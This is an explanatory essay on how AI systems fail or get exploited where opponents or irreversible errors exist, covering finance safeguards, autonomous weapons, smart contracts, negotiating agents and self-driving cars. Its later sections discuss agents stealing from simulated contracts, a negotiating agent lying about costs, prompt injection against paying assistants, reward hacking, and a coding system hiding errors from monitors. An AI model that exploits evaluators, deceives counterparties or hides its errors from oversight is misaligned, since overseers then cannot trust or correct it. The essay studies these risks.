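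Payne cites two studies from 2024 with similar findings. In one, by Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. In the other, by Lamparth and colleagues, models playing out a crisis between the United States and China were more aggressive than human experts.

But Payne's game was more like Go than a real crisis is. Every contest produced a winner, and 86% ended in a knockout, so the models had good reason to play to win and little reason to seek the settlements that Fearon describes. No people played the game for comparison. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios' other details. All three models have since been superseded. The results are a good reason to test a model, particularly with a deadline, before letting it advise anyone in a crisis, but they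 don't establish how often such advice would lead to war.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically bans or limits weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed agreement with 128 member states. Their latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a promise to develop new rules within two years, but it did not settle whether those rules will be legally binding. The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

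António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons to start in 2026. Brazil and six other countries tried to open them but failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists say drones that can strike independently have already appeared in a few conflicts, though not yet on a large scale.

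The convention works by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. The states most able to build these weapons have the most to lose by holding back alone, even if a shared limit would make them all safer. Fearon described the same difficulty with binding promises. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel landmines got a treaty that way in 1997, but the United States and Russia never joined it.

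## Rules and devices that limit or undo errors

A stock exchange can impose rules on everyone who trades there, whereas two opposing armies have no common authority to do so. Such rules change an error's recoverability, meaning how much harm one wrong action can do if everything afterwards goes right. A mistyped order costs nothing if the computer rejects it, but perhaps millions if the computer passes it on. How severely a domain punishes errors therefore depends partly on how people have designed it. Designers can stop the agent that makes an error, stop everyone, undo the result, keep each error small, or allow more time for somebody to notice.

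### Spending limits and kill switches

Suppose a broker allows a client's program £10 million of outstanding orders. Before passing on a new order, the broker's computer adds the order's value to the total and rejects the order if the sum is over the limit. With £8 million outstanding, an order for £1 million goes through and one for £3 million doesn't. However badly the program malfunctions, it can't commit more than £10 million.

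The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) set out rule 15c3-5, which requires American brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach it. These controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that look like mistakes. Knight Capital had a $2 million limit in 2012, but it did not block any orders.

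Brokers choose their own thresholds. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, lists firms that set thresholds that are unreasonable for their kind of business, and firms that run several separate controls without considering them together. Ten systems with a limit of £10 million each allow £100 million in total. Similarly, if a bank queries only card payments over £1,000, a thief can make 20 payments of £900 with a stolen card.

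A kill switch cancels an agent's waiting orders and blocks new ones, which helps with errors that existing limits don't cover. It doesn't sell what the agent has already bought. If the agent was halfway through a pair of trades meant to offset each other, switching it off leaves the firm with only one of them. An attacker who can trip the switch can stop a firm from trading for the day without tampering with its trading program.

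### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell $58 million of shares, but typed the amount into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for the value. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The details come from the *Final Notice* (2024) of the FCA, Britain's markets regulator, and the *Final Notice* (2024) of the PRA, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms.

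At 8:56 a window appeared with 711 alerts, but only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the alerts were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The trader overrode all the rest, which were soft blocks. A second window then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | What happened | Value still active |
|---|---|---|
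| Order entry | The trader filled in the wrong box | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks | Stopped $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading program | Stopped seven orders | $189 billion |
| Checks during trading | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| 9:10 | The trader noticed and cancelled the rest | None, after sales of $1.4 billion |

The trading program did more to contain the error than any of the warnings, because it was designed to sell in small pieces over the whole day. Citigroup lost $48 million. At the same rate of loss, selling the remaining $26 billion would have cost nearly $900 million, and a sale that large would probably have pushed prices down much further. During the actual sale, an index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

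A hard block on total value would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but the London desk had only a limit of $2 billion per company, so an order covering 349 companies could reach $698 billion. Citigroup later cut that limit to $250 million. On its own, the new limit would still allow an order of $87 billion, about 1,500 times what the trader intended.

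Human monitoring didn't help either. Because of staff leave, the usual team had handed monitoring to another desk, which did not act on 284 alerts. Software hid most of the alerts from a separate team, which sent an email about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

### Price bands and the morning of 24 August 2015

A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, including those who have made no mistake. After the 2010 flash crash, American exchanges developed one for individual shares called *limit up-limit down*, which began in April 2013. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a guide for investors on the SEC's website, the exchanges take a share's average price over the previous five minutes and forbid trades more than a set percentage above or below it. For many large companies the band is 5%, so a share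 that has averaged $40 can't trade below $38 or above $42. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes, far longer than the five-second pause of 2010.

These bands would have prevented Accenture's fall to one cent in the flash crash. A share can still fall a long way in several steps, because the band follows the average price, but the fall is slower and buyers have time to arrive.

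The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the system of price bands permanent, citing evidence that it had reduced brief, extreme price swings. When a price reached the edge of its band, it left the edge in less than five seconds over 90% of the time. Choosing the width is a compromise, because wide bands let through bad prices while narrow ones interrupt trading when a share's value really has changed. The exchanges had been doubling the bands for the first 15 minutes of each day, when prices move most. The SEC let them stop doing this in order to prevent more erroneous trades, although past data suggested that the number of pauses in that period could quadruple.

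The bands performed worst on the morning of 24 August 2015, after share prices fell in Asia. Staff at the New York Stock Exchange open some shares partly by hand on volatile days, and many opened late that morning. Funds that held those shares were already trading, so people had to price the funds without knowing what the shares were worth. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016), there were 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 funds and similar products. One financial adviser had left orders to sell clients' funds if they fell by 15%, but some had fallen by 30% before he could sell.

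The United States also has a market-wide circuit breaker, which stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20%, it closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply after 3:25 p.m. On 24 August the most heavily traded fund that tracks the index fell 7.8%, but the breaker did not trip. SEC staff explained, in text reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, that the official index still used Friday's prices for shares that hadn't opened in New York, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%. For example, if half of an index has fallen 8% and the other half still counts at Friday's price, the index shows a fall of 4%.

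A 15-minute halt might only have delayed the recovery, because the fund reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. Restarting trade in individual shares was a more obvious problem. ICI, a trade body for investment funds, thought the exchanges' differing rules for doing so may have added to the volatility. Since November 2017, trading in a halted share has resumed only after its main exchange has held an auction.

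### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. If an index of 300 large companies fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it fell 7%, the market closed for the day. The index fell 5% on 4 January, the first trading day. When trading resumed, investors hurried to sell before the second limit could stop them, and the index's loss reached 7% in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On 7 January, the loss reached 7% one minute after trading resumed, as DW's *China shares trade suspended* reported, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening.

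The authorities suspended the breaker that evening. In Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator says the breaker wasn't the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good. The limits were low for such a volatile market. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, notes that they would have halted trading 20 times in the previous summer alone. They were also very close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would leave investors unable to sell until the next day. In the US, the market has to fall six more points after the first halt to trigger another 15-minute halt.

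Economists call this rush a *magnet effect*, because the threshold seems to pull prices towards it. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) predict the effect from a mathematical model and find support for the model in market data. As prices approach the limit, they become more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. But WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, found that traders in the United States tended to hold back just before the halts of March 2020, when early news of the pandemic tripped the American breaker four times. Both results may be right, since being caught in a 15-minute halt costs much less than being locked in overnight.

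The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by a committee of exchanges and trading firms, also concludes that the March 2020 halts seem to have calmed the market without causing harm. No day had a second halt, though the index still closed 12% down on 16 March. Nobody knows what would have happened without the halts, and exchanges have an interest in finding that their safeguards work.

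### Cancelled trades, backups and chargebacks

An exchange can cancel a completed trade as *clearly erroneous* if its price was too far from the price shortly before. After the flash crash, American exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60% away from the price at 2:40 p.m., so someone who had sold at 59% below that price still had to accept the loss.

Cancelling a trade can hurt an innocent buyer. Suppose a share normally costs $40, and during a crash a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 each and immediately sells them on another exchange at $30, for a profit of $15,000. If the first exchange cancels the purchase, the trader has sold 1,000 shares without owning any and must buy them at $40, for a loss of $10,000. Traders who fear this will stay out of the next crash, when buyers are most needed. The SEC similarly argued for preventing bad trades rather than cancelling them, so that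 traders can count on their completed trades standing.

A lenient rule would also invite abuse, since a trader could keep the profitable trades and report the others as mistakes. Nasdaq, which runs the Stockholm exchange, saw no reason to cancel the trades in Citigroup's 2022 error because its own systems had worked normally, according to ForexLive's *Citi acknowledged that one of its trading desks was behind a flash* (2022). In July 2025, Nasdaq cancelled trades in Stockholm, Helsinki and Iceland after a fault in its own technology, according to The TRADE's *Nasdaq Nordic and Baltic trading back up and running after technical glitch*.

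Backups can undo damage without taking anything from anyone else. A company hit by ransomware can wipe its machines and restore the previous day's copies of its files, although this doesn't make stolen data secret again. Many criminals therefore look for the backups and destroy them first. A copy on a connected server protects against accidents but not against an intruder with an administrator's password, so careful companies keep another copy offline.

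In *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) asks whether banks should be able to rebuild their core systems on empty machines, or take over one another's basic functions in an emergency, as in a Ukrainian scheme launched in 2022.

In a card payment *chargeback*, the customer's bank takes the money back from the shop if, say, the goods never arrived. A dishonest customer can keep the goods and still claim the money. Breeden lists disputes over mistaken purchases by AI agents, including who should pay for them, among the big issues still to settle.

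### Staged releases and separated networks

If CrowdStrike had first sent its faulty 2024 update to 1% of machines and waited, it might have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. A staged release like this only works if somebody watches the first group and that group resembles the rest. It also leaves old and new versions running at the same time, and at Knight Capital the one server that still had the old code caused the loss. With a security patch, waiting leaves the remaining machines open to attack.

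Separating networks limits how far a failure can spread. Suppose each of ten offices has a 1% chance per year of an infection that destroys every computer it can reach. If the offices share a network, the chance of losing all ten in a year is about 10%. If their networks are separate, the company loses an average of one office every ten years, and losing all ten in the same year is practically impossible. This assumes the infections are independent, but an intruder can attack all ten offices with a password that works in every office or a flaw in software they all use.

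### Confirmation and hotlines

Asking a person to confirm an action gives them a chance to spot a mistake, but they may miss it, as the Citigroup trader did when clicking "OK" on $196 billion. AI agents make the problem worse because they can propose so many actions. If an agent proposes 10,000 a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, one day's proposals take 83 hours to check. If one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 99.9% of the time, so experience will do little to discourage the habit.

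Attackers take advantage of tired reviewers too. Someone who has stolen a password can repeatedly send login requests to the owner's phone until the owner approves one to make them stop. It is probably better to ask for confirmation rarely, and mainly for irreversible actions.

A hotline gives governments more time by letting their leaders ask each other what is happening before they respond. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after slow communications had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A hotline can help clear up a false alarm or an accident, but a government planning a surprise attack could use it to reassure its victim.

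### Should there be a circuit breaker for AI agents?

For years the Bank of England maintained that existing rules were enough to deal with AI (Seers, 2026). In her June 2026 speech, Breeden said that those rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind, and that involving a person in every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic. She raised the possibility of guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The idea is still under study, and the simulated markets of the Bank's Logos project could help test it. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

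Existing circuit breakers already halt trading for everyone, but halting only AI agents would be harder. An exchange can't see whether a person, a fixed rule or a language model chose an order, so it would need firms to label their agents. A firm that has lost control of an agent may not have labelled it properly.

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests controlling agents through payment systems. Agents can't do much in the economy without access to money, so withdrawing that access would work as a kill switch. One possible rule is compulsory registration. This approach seems better suited to agents that shop or pay bills than to those that trade, because payment for shares usually changes hands a day or more after the trade, long after a sudden crash is over.

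Halting only the agents could also make a crash worse. Suppose there are 100 sell orders and 100 buy orders, and agents placed 60 of the sell orders and 80 of the buy orders. Removing the agents' orders would leave 40 sell orders and only 20 buy orders. Somebody would also have to decide within seconds whether the agents were malfunctioning or reacting correctly to bad news. Agents that learn from experience might discover that it pays to sell just before the market reaches a known threshold, as Chinese investors did in 2016.

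### What has no counterpart in war

Circuit breakers and cancelled trades work because an exchange has authority over both the buyer and the seller. In war, the closest equivalent to a circuit breaker is a ceasefire, but both sides have to agree to it. The winning side may refuse, and the losing side may use the pause to rearm. War has no real equivalent to cancelling a trade. The closest substitute is compensation, which the United States eventually paid to the families of people killed on Iran Air flight 655.

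An army can adopt most of the other devices by itself, though an enemy will look for ways round them.

| Device | Possible military version | What an enemy might do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the agent | A drone that disarms itself outside a set area | Stay just outside the area |
| Kill switch | A radio signal that recalls the drone | Jam the signal or fake it |
| Backup | A spare command post | Destroy it first |
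| Separation | Aircraft spread over many bases | Attack the least protected bases |
| Human confirmation | An officer who must approve each strike | Send so many decoys that the officer can't check them all |

An army that makes its officers approve each strike is also at a disadvantage, because it can't make the enemy's officers do the same. Brokers don't have this problem because the SEC can make all of them check their orders, so a careful firm doesn't lose business to a faster rival that skips the checks.

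## Which AI deployments resemble Go and which do not

Most AI systems do jobs outside trading and warfare, such as answering customers, checking payments, writing code, reading scans and buying things. These jobs differ widely in how much harm an error does and whether anyone is looking for errors to exploit. An owner can roughly estimate both before deploying a system.

### Five questions about a deployment

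1. Does anyone gain when the system gets something wrong?
2. Can they test the system cheaply and often?
3. What does one error cost?
4. Can somebody reverse it in time?
5. Can the system decline to act?

People who have a motive to exploit an AI system and can easily test it become opponents who optimize against it. A domain is more forgiving when errors are small and more likely to be reversible. Being able to decline to act helps with both, provided the system notices that something is wrong.

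For an attacker who wants money, the motive and the tests fit into one condition. An attack pays if

p × g > c

where p is the chance that one try succeeds, g is the attacker's gain from a success and c is the cost of a try. If a false refund claim brings in £50 and costs 10p to make, it pays as soon as more than one claim in 500 succeeds. The owner's loss does not appear in this condition, so the owner has to ask about the damage separately.

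The answers below are judgments about typical deployments, and particular ones will differ.

| Deployment | Who gains from its errors? | Can they test it cheaply and often? | What does one error cost? | Can somebody reverse it in time? | Can it decline to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contracts | Thieves | Yes, on a private copy | Up to all the money held | Rarely | Only with a pause function |
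| Purchasing and negotiating agents | The other party | Often | Usually part of one price | Sometimes | Yes |
| Fraud and spam filters | Thieves and spammers | Yes | One payment, or a few seconds | Often | Yes, by holding the item |
| Self-driving cars | Almost nobody | Rarely | Possibly lives | No | Partly, by stopping |
| Medical diagnosis | Almost nobody | Rarely | Possibly a life | Sometimes, after another test | Yes, by asking a doctor |
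| Customer-service agents that can pay | Dishonest customers | Yes | One refund, unless repeated | Sometimes | Yes, by asking staff |
| Coding assistants | Usually nobody | Sometimes | A few minutes, or a deleted database | Usually, with backups | Yes |
| Tutoring | Students who want the answers | Yes | A misunderstanding | Usually | Yes |
| Trading | Other traders | Yes, at some risk | Little, unless repeated | Rarely | Usually |
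| Cybersecurity | Criminals and spies | Often, in private | One machine, or a whole network | Partly | Sometimes, by disconnecting |
| War | The enemy | Seldom | Lives | No | Seldom |

Whether a medical AI system faces an opponent depends more on its purpose than on its technology. A tumour doesn't adapt to the program that reads the scan, so the program's error rate on past patients is a good guide to future ones if the patients and scanners are similar. But if an insurer used the same program to decide which treatments to pay for, a dishonest clinic could submit slightly different images and learn which ones bring in money. The program's old error rate would then no longer predict how often it will be wrong.

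Tutoring is unusual because the person who gains from an error is also the one it harms. A student may try ten ways of getting an AI tutor to write an essay, and one may work. The student learns less that evening, but a teacher can still notice and correct the problem.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain. It holds and moves money according to its code, without human approval. Anyone can usually read that code, copy the ledger and rehearse a theft on the copy, much as KataGo's attackers practised against a fixed version of the program. In November 2025 a thief used a rounding error to take over $120 million from users of Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies.

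Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested whether AI agents could commit such thefts. They gave ten models simulated blockchains containing 405 contracts that real thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models robbed 207 of the contracts, taking $550 million in simulated money. The models might have read about the older thefts during training, so the researchers separately examined contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models together robbed 56% of those, taking up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that sum, so the total reflects how much money a few contracts held more than how hard they were to rob.

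All of those contracts had a known weakness, which a real attacker would first have to find. The researchers therefore ran two of the models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. One of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476 to run, or $1.22 per contract. In the condition above, p is 2/2,849, g is about $1,847 and c is $1.22, so each try brought in about $1.30 on average, for a profit of 8 cents. If the cost of a try fell by half, the profit would be about nine times as large. Four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

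Owners can run the same tools before they publish a contract, but it is less clear whether the tools help owners as much as they help thieves. In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built tests from 541 real incidents. The best combination of agent and model scored 43.7% on exploiting flaws and 23.4% on repairing them. By contrast, *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) reports that the earlier EVMBench study concluded that agents have more trouble finding flaws than fixing them. A gap like the one in CyberChainBench would not be surprising, because a thief needs only one way to take the money, while a repair has to stop the theft and leave everything else working. Many contracts are also hard to change once they are running, so a late repair may be no use.

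Smart contracts are probably the closest civilian match to Go. Their errors can do more lasting harm, because an attacker can take the money a contract holds, whereas a Go program that loses can play again.

### Agents that bargain with each other

In every deal, a purchasing agent faces someone who gains from its mistakes, but both sides also want to reach agreement. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, give the example of a bag of rice that is worth $2 to the buyer and $1 to the seller. Any price between those two leaves both better off, like a peaceful settlement between Fearon's two states, and if they fail to agree, they forgo a combined gain of $1.

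Using a weaker agent to bargain costs money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over real products such as phones, cars and houses. When weaker models sold to a strong model, they took in 7% to 14% less than a copy of the strong model did, or 9.5% less on average. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. A shop that buys goods for £80 and normally sells them for £100 would lose nearly half its profit if its prices fell by 9.5%.

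Some errors were cruder. The worst model, Qwen2.5-7B, went over its user's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the best. Some buyers' agents revealed a generous budget early on. The sellers then quoted prices close to it, and the agents agreed to pay more than the list price. These models were from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel trial runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku got $38 for the same bike from the same buyer.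 Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and errors that nobody notices are hard to reverse, even if each costs only a few dollars.

In these experiments the stronger agents did better, but their play was often far from the best response to their opponent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues told some agents the other side's limit and left the other side to guess. In theory the informed agent should take most of the gain, but with all five models the uninformed agent got the larger share. When two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained and only the seller knew both limits, the buyer got 70% of the gain. The uninformed agent tended to open with an ambitious demand, and the informed one gave way. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that agents worked out accurately what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use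 it to get better terms. The opening offers largely decided the outcome.

Training can close this gap. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to maximise profit, the agents got better deals and became less honest. Training the buyer and the seller together lowered their combined gain. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports experiments in which a trained buyer faced a seller that begged for a quick sale. Training cut the share of over-budget prices from 7.81% to 0.20%, and the buyer kept about 70% of the gain in the deals it made. Training that makes an agent safer for its owner can therefore also make it a more dangerous opponent for others.

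An opponent doesn't always need training to exploit an AI agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a good product. A business could exploit this bias by answering first.

How much an agent loses by bargaining badly also depends on whether it can walk away. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a buyer, Claude Sonnet 5, that agreed to pay 55 for something worth 41.4 to it. A safeguard blocked the trade, so the buyer lost nothing. In another case, a seller whose costs were 22.4 made a false claim about them and then turned down an offer of 26. The seller missed a gain of 3.6, and the buyer missed a gain of 0.6.

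Delay in negotiation also hurts both sides. In the simulated supply contracts of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), AI agents reached agreement 98% to 99% of the time and, ignoring the cost of delay, achieved about 95% of the possible gain. But they took around three rounds, where ideal bargainers would have needed one or two, and counting the cost of that delay reduced their gain to about two thirds of what was possible.

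### Self-driving cars

Almost nobody gains from a car crash, so a self-driving car's average record is much more informative than a Go program's. Kusano and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

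Even 56.7 million miles is too little driving to compare a fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. Americans suffer about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about 0.7 deaths over that distance. A fleet with no deaths might be much safer than human drivers or no safer at all. In an unforgiving domain without opponents, the main difficulty is collecting enough evidence about rare events.

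Stopping usually makes a car safer, but not always. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a sensible precaution after most collisions, but the car had not recognised where she was.

Self-driving cars face a few opponents. In 2023 protesters in San Francisco found they could immobilise a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The trick was easy and worked repeatedly, and no one could have predicted it from the cars' crash record. Because it exploited the cars' caution, it blocked streets rather than causing injuries. Someone who wanted to cause a crash would have to stand in a public road and risk prison, which limits the number of attempts. This protection would disappear if an attacker could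 reach the whole fleet through its software.

### How a deployment changes place

A deployment can move to a different row of the table even if the AI model stays the same. Suppose an assistant only summarises its owner's notes. Nobody gains from its errors, and the owner can check the summary. If it also starts reading email from strangers, anyone can try a prompt injection, but a successful attacker gets only a misleading summary. If it instead has a payment card and reads nothing from outside, it may waste money by accident, but a thief has no easy way to influence it.

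An assistant that can both pay by card and read email from strangers is much closer to Go. Suppose one malicious email in 200 succeeds, which is about the rate against the most robust model in the later of the two public contests. An attacker who sends 10,000 emails to assistants that can each spend £200 gets about £10,000. Stricter spending rules can reduce this without making the model any harder to fool. Lowering the limit to £20 cuts it to £1,000. Allowing payments only to shops the owner has already approved may cut it to almost nothing, because the thief would have to own one of the shops.

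A customer-service agent's work also becomes more like Go when the agent can pay out money. Suppose it handles 10,000 honest conversations a month and wrongly grants a £40 refund in one out of 1,000. The company loses £400. If a group of fraudsters finds a story that works half the time and tries it in 2,000 conversations, the company loses £40,000. The company could limit the loss by checking each claim against a real purchase, or by holding refunds for a day so that staff can cancel them.

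An AI system can also attract opponents by becoming popular. A coding assistant sometimes invents the name of a software package that doesn't exist. If this happens to one programmer, the code fails to run and the programmer fixes it. But if a million programmers use the same assistant and it keeps inventing the same name, a criminal has a reason to publish a malicious package under that name. Programmers who run the assistant's code may then install the criminal's package.

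### Will more capable systems still be exploitable?

All of this assumes that AI systems will keep having weaknesses that opponents can find. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Adam Gleave and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI argue that they probably will. Researchers showed in 2013 that tiny changes to a picture could fool image classifiers, and a decade of work had not solved the problem. Gleave and colleagues knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Their evidence included the attacks on KataGo.

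They also describe a trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. One of the best defended image classifiers of 2022 classified about 84% of ordinary pictures correctly, a level that undefended classifiers had reached four years earlier. A company that competes on ordinary performance may not want to accept lower accuracy.

In 2023, Gleave and colleagues gave personal estimates of a 20% chance that researchers solve the problem before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that they solve it later, and a 35% chance that they never do. Their standard for a solution is fairly low. It requires only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, so a system that attackers can trick into giving up 10% more in a trade would still pass. The weak sellers in Zhu and colleagues' experiments mostly met that standard. The disagreement about whether results from Go apply to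 other domains is therefore partly about which errors count.

Cryptography offers a hopeful precedent. For centuries people broke nearly every cipher, but the AES standard of 2001 has survived intense study. However, a cipher does one precisely defined job, while a general assistant has to interpret whatever people send it.

### When training acts as the opponent

Gleave and colleagues worry most about a contest inside the training process. Developers often train a model on human ratings of its answers. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the ratings, and then adjust the main model to score highly on it. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, training will push the main model towards giving such answers. Gleave and colleagues note that reward models have given high scores to gibberish.

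The main model can learn to exploit the reward model's errors without any person or program intending it. Its score rises when the reward model errs, and training tests the reward model a huge number of times, so the answer to each of the first two of the five questions is yes. Gleave and colleagues therefore rate the risk of exploitation as high for this method and low to medium for copying human examples, which doesn't reward a model for finding errors in a judge.

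The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replies that the problem mostly means developers need more data. As training goes on, people can rate the main model's latest answers. If it has begun to produce gibberish, they will give those answers low ratings, which developers can use to update the reward model. The reward model only has to be right about the answers the main model is currently likely to give. Greenblatt adds that larger models have needed less data for this, and that an exploited reward model would usually just lead to a worse product, which companies have a strong incentive to fix.

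Gleave accepts much of this where people can judge the answers, but thinks the amount of extra data could be enormous. Suppose an answer can combine any of 20 tricks. People might need to correct only 20 examples if the reward model learns to recognise each trick separately, but about a million (2²⁰) if it has to see every combination. KataGo's defences repeatedly failed against new versions of the ring, which suggests that learning can sometimes be closer to the second case than one would hope.

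Developers training a model have an advantage that KataGo's defenders lacked, because they can respond last. After the main model finds a weakness in the reward model, they can collect new ratings to correct it, and repeat this until the main model stops finding weaknesses. They can also return the main model to an earlier state and retrain it with the corrected reward model, as Gleave and colleagues suggest, so that the reward model only has to avoid repeating the same mistake.

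Greenblatt's reply depends on people recognising bad answers. Gleave and colleagues mention a system that learned during training to appear to grasp an object without doing so, which fooled the people rating it. More ratings from the same people would have reinforced the trick. So the reply is persuasive for work that people can check, such as a short summary, and much weaker for a long proof or a large program that they can't. Gleave also worries that a model may learn to deceive its judges before anyone corrects it, and that later training might teach it to hide the deception better. Greenblatt doubts that such brief episodes have much lasting effect, and neither offers an experiment that settles the question.

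### Does better planning win in a noisy world?

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman question a different part of the comparison. Go programs win by looking further ahead than people can. Barak and Edelman argue that this is worth much less in business or politics, where chance and the reactions of many people make the distant future unpredictable for everyone. They expect AI to excel at tasks whose results people can check fairly soon, such as engineering, but to have much less of an advantage in setting long-term strategy. People would also have their own AI tools, so an AI would not be competing against unaided humans.

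If a forecast starts with an error of 0.1% and the error doubles every day, it exceeds 100% after ten days and the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely gains only another ten days. In Go, however, the rules determine exactly what each move does, and only the opponent's choices are uncertain.

Barak and Edelman also cite test scores from the Swedish army. Heads of large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors 1.2, although the company heads earned three times as much as the doctors. Paul Christiano considers this weak evidence. Boards choose chief executives for experience and many other qualities, so the scores don't show that more ability wouldn't help.

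Christiano's main reply is that AI systems could cause serious trouble without being better long-term planners than people. Suppose a company rewards a coding system for good results in the first hour after a release. The system might learn to hide errors from the monitoring tools. If the company discovers this a month later and penalises it, training may teach the system to stop tampering, or only to avoid tampering that someone would find within a month. Repeating the correction could favour systems that plan further ahead, even though nobody intended this. For errors that eventually come to light, one plausible answer is that the company would look for a proper solution because hidden errors would hurt its profits.

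Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and simple settings. It has achieved more since then, but their point about unpredictability doesn't depend on that and is still a good reason to doubt that a program could plan a ten-year business strategy as reliably as it plans a game of Go. The point is much less reassuring about smart contracts or assistants that read strangers' email, because an attacker there can succeed in a single step and see the result within seconds, long before unpredictable events could disrupt the plan.
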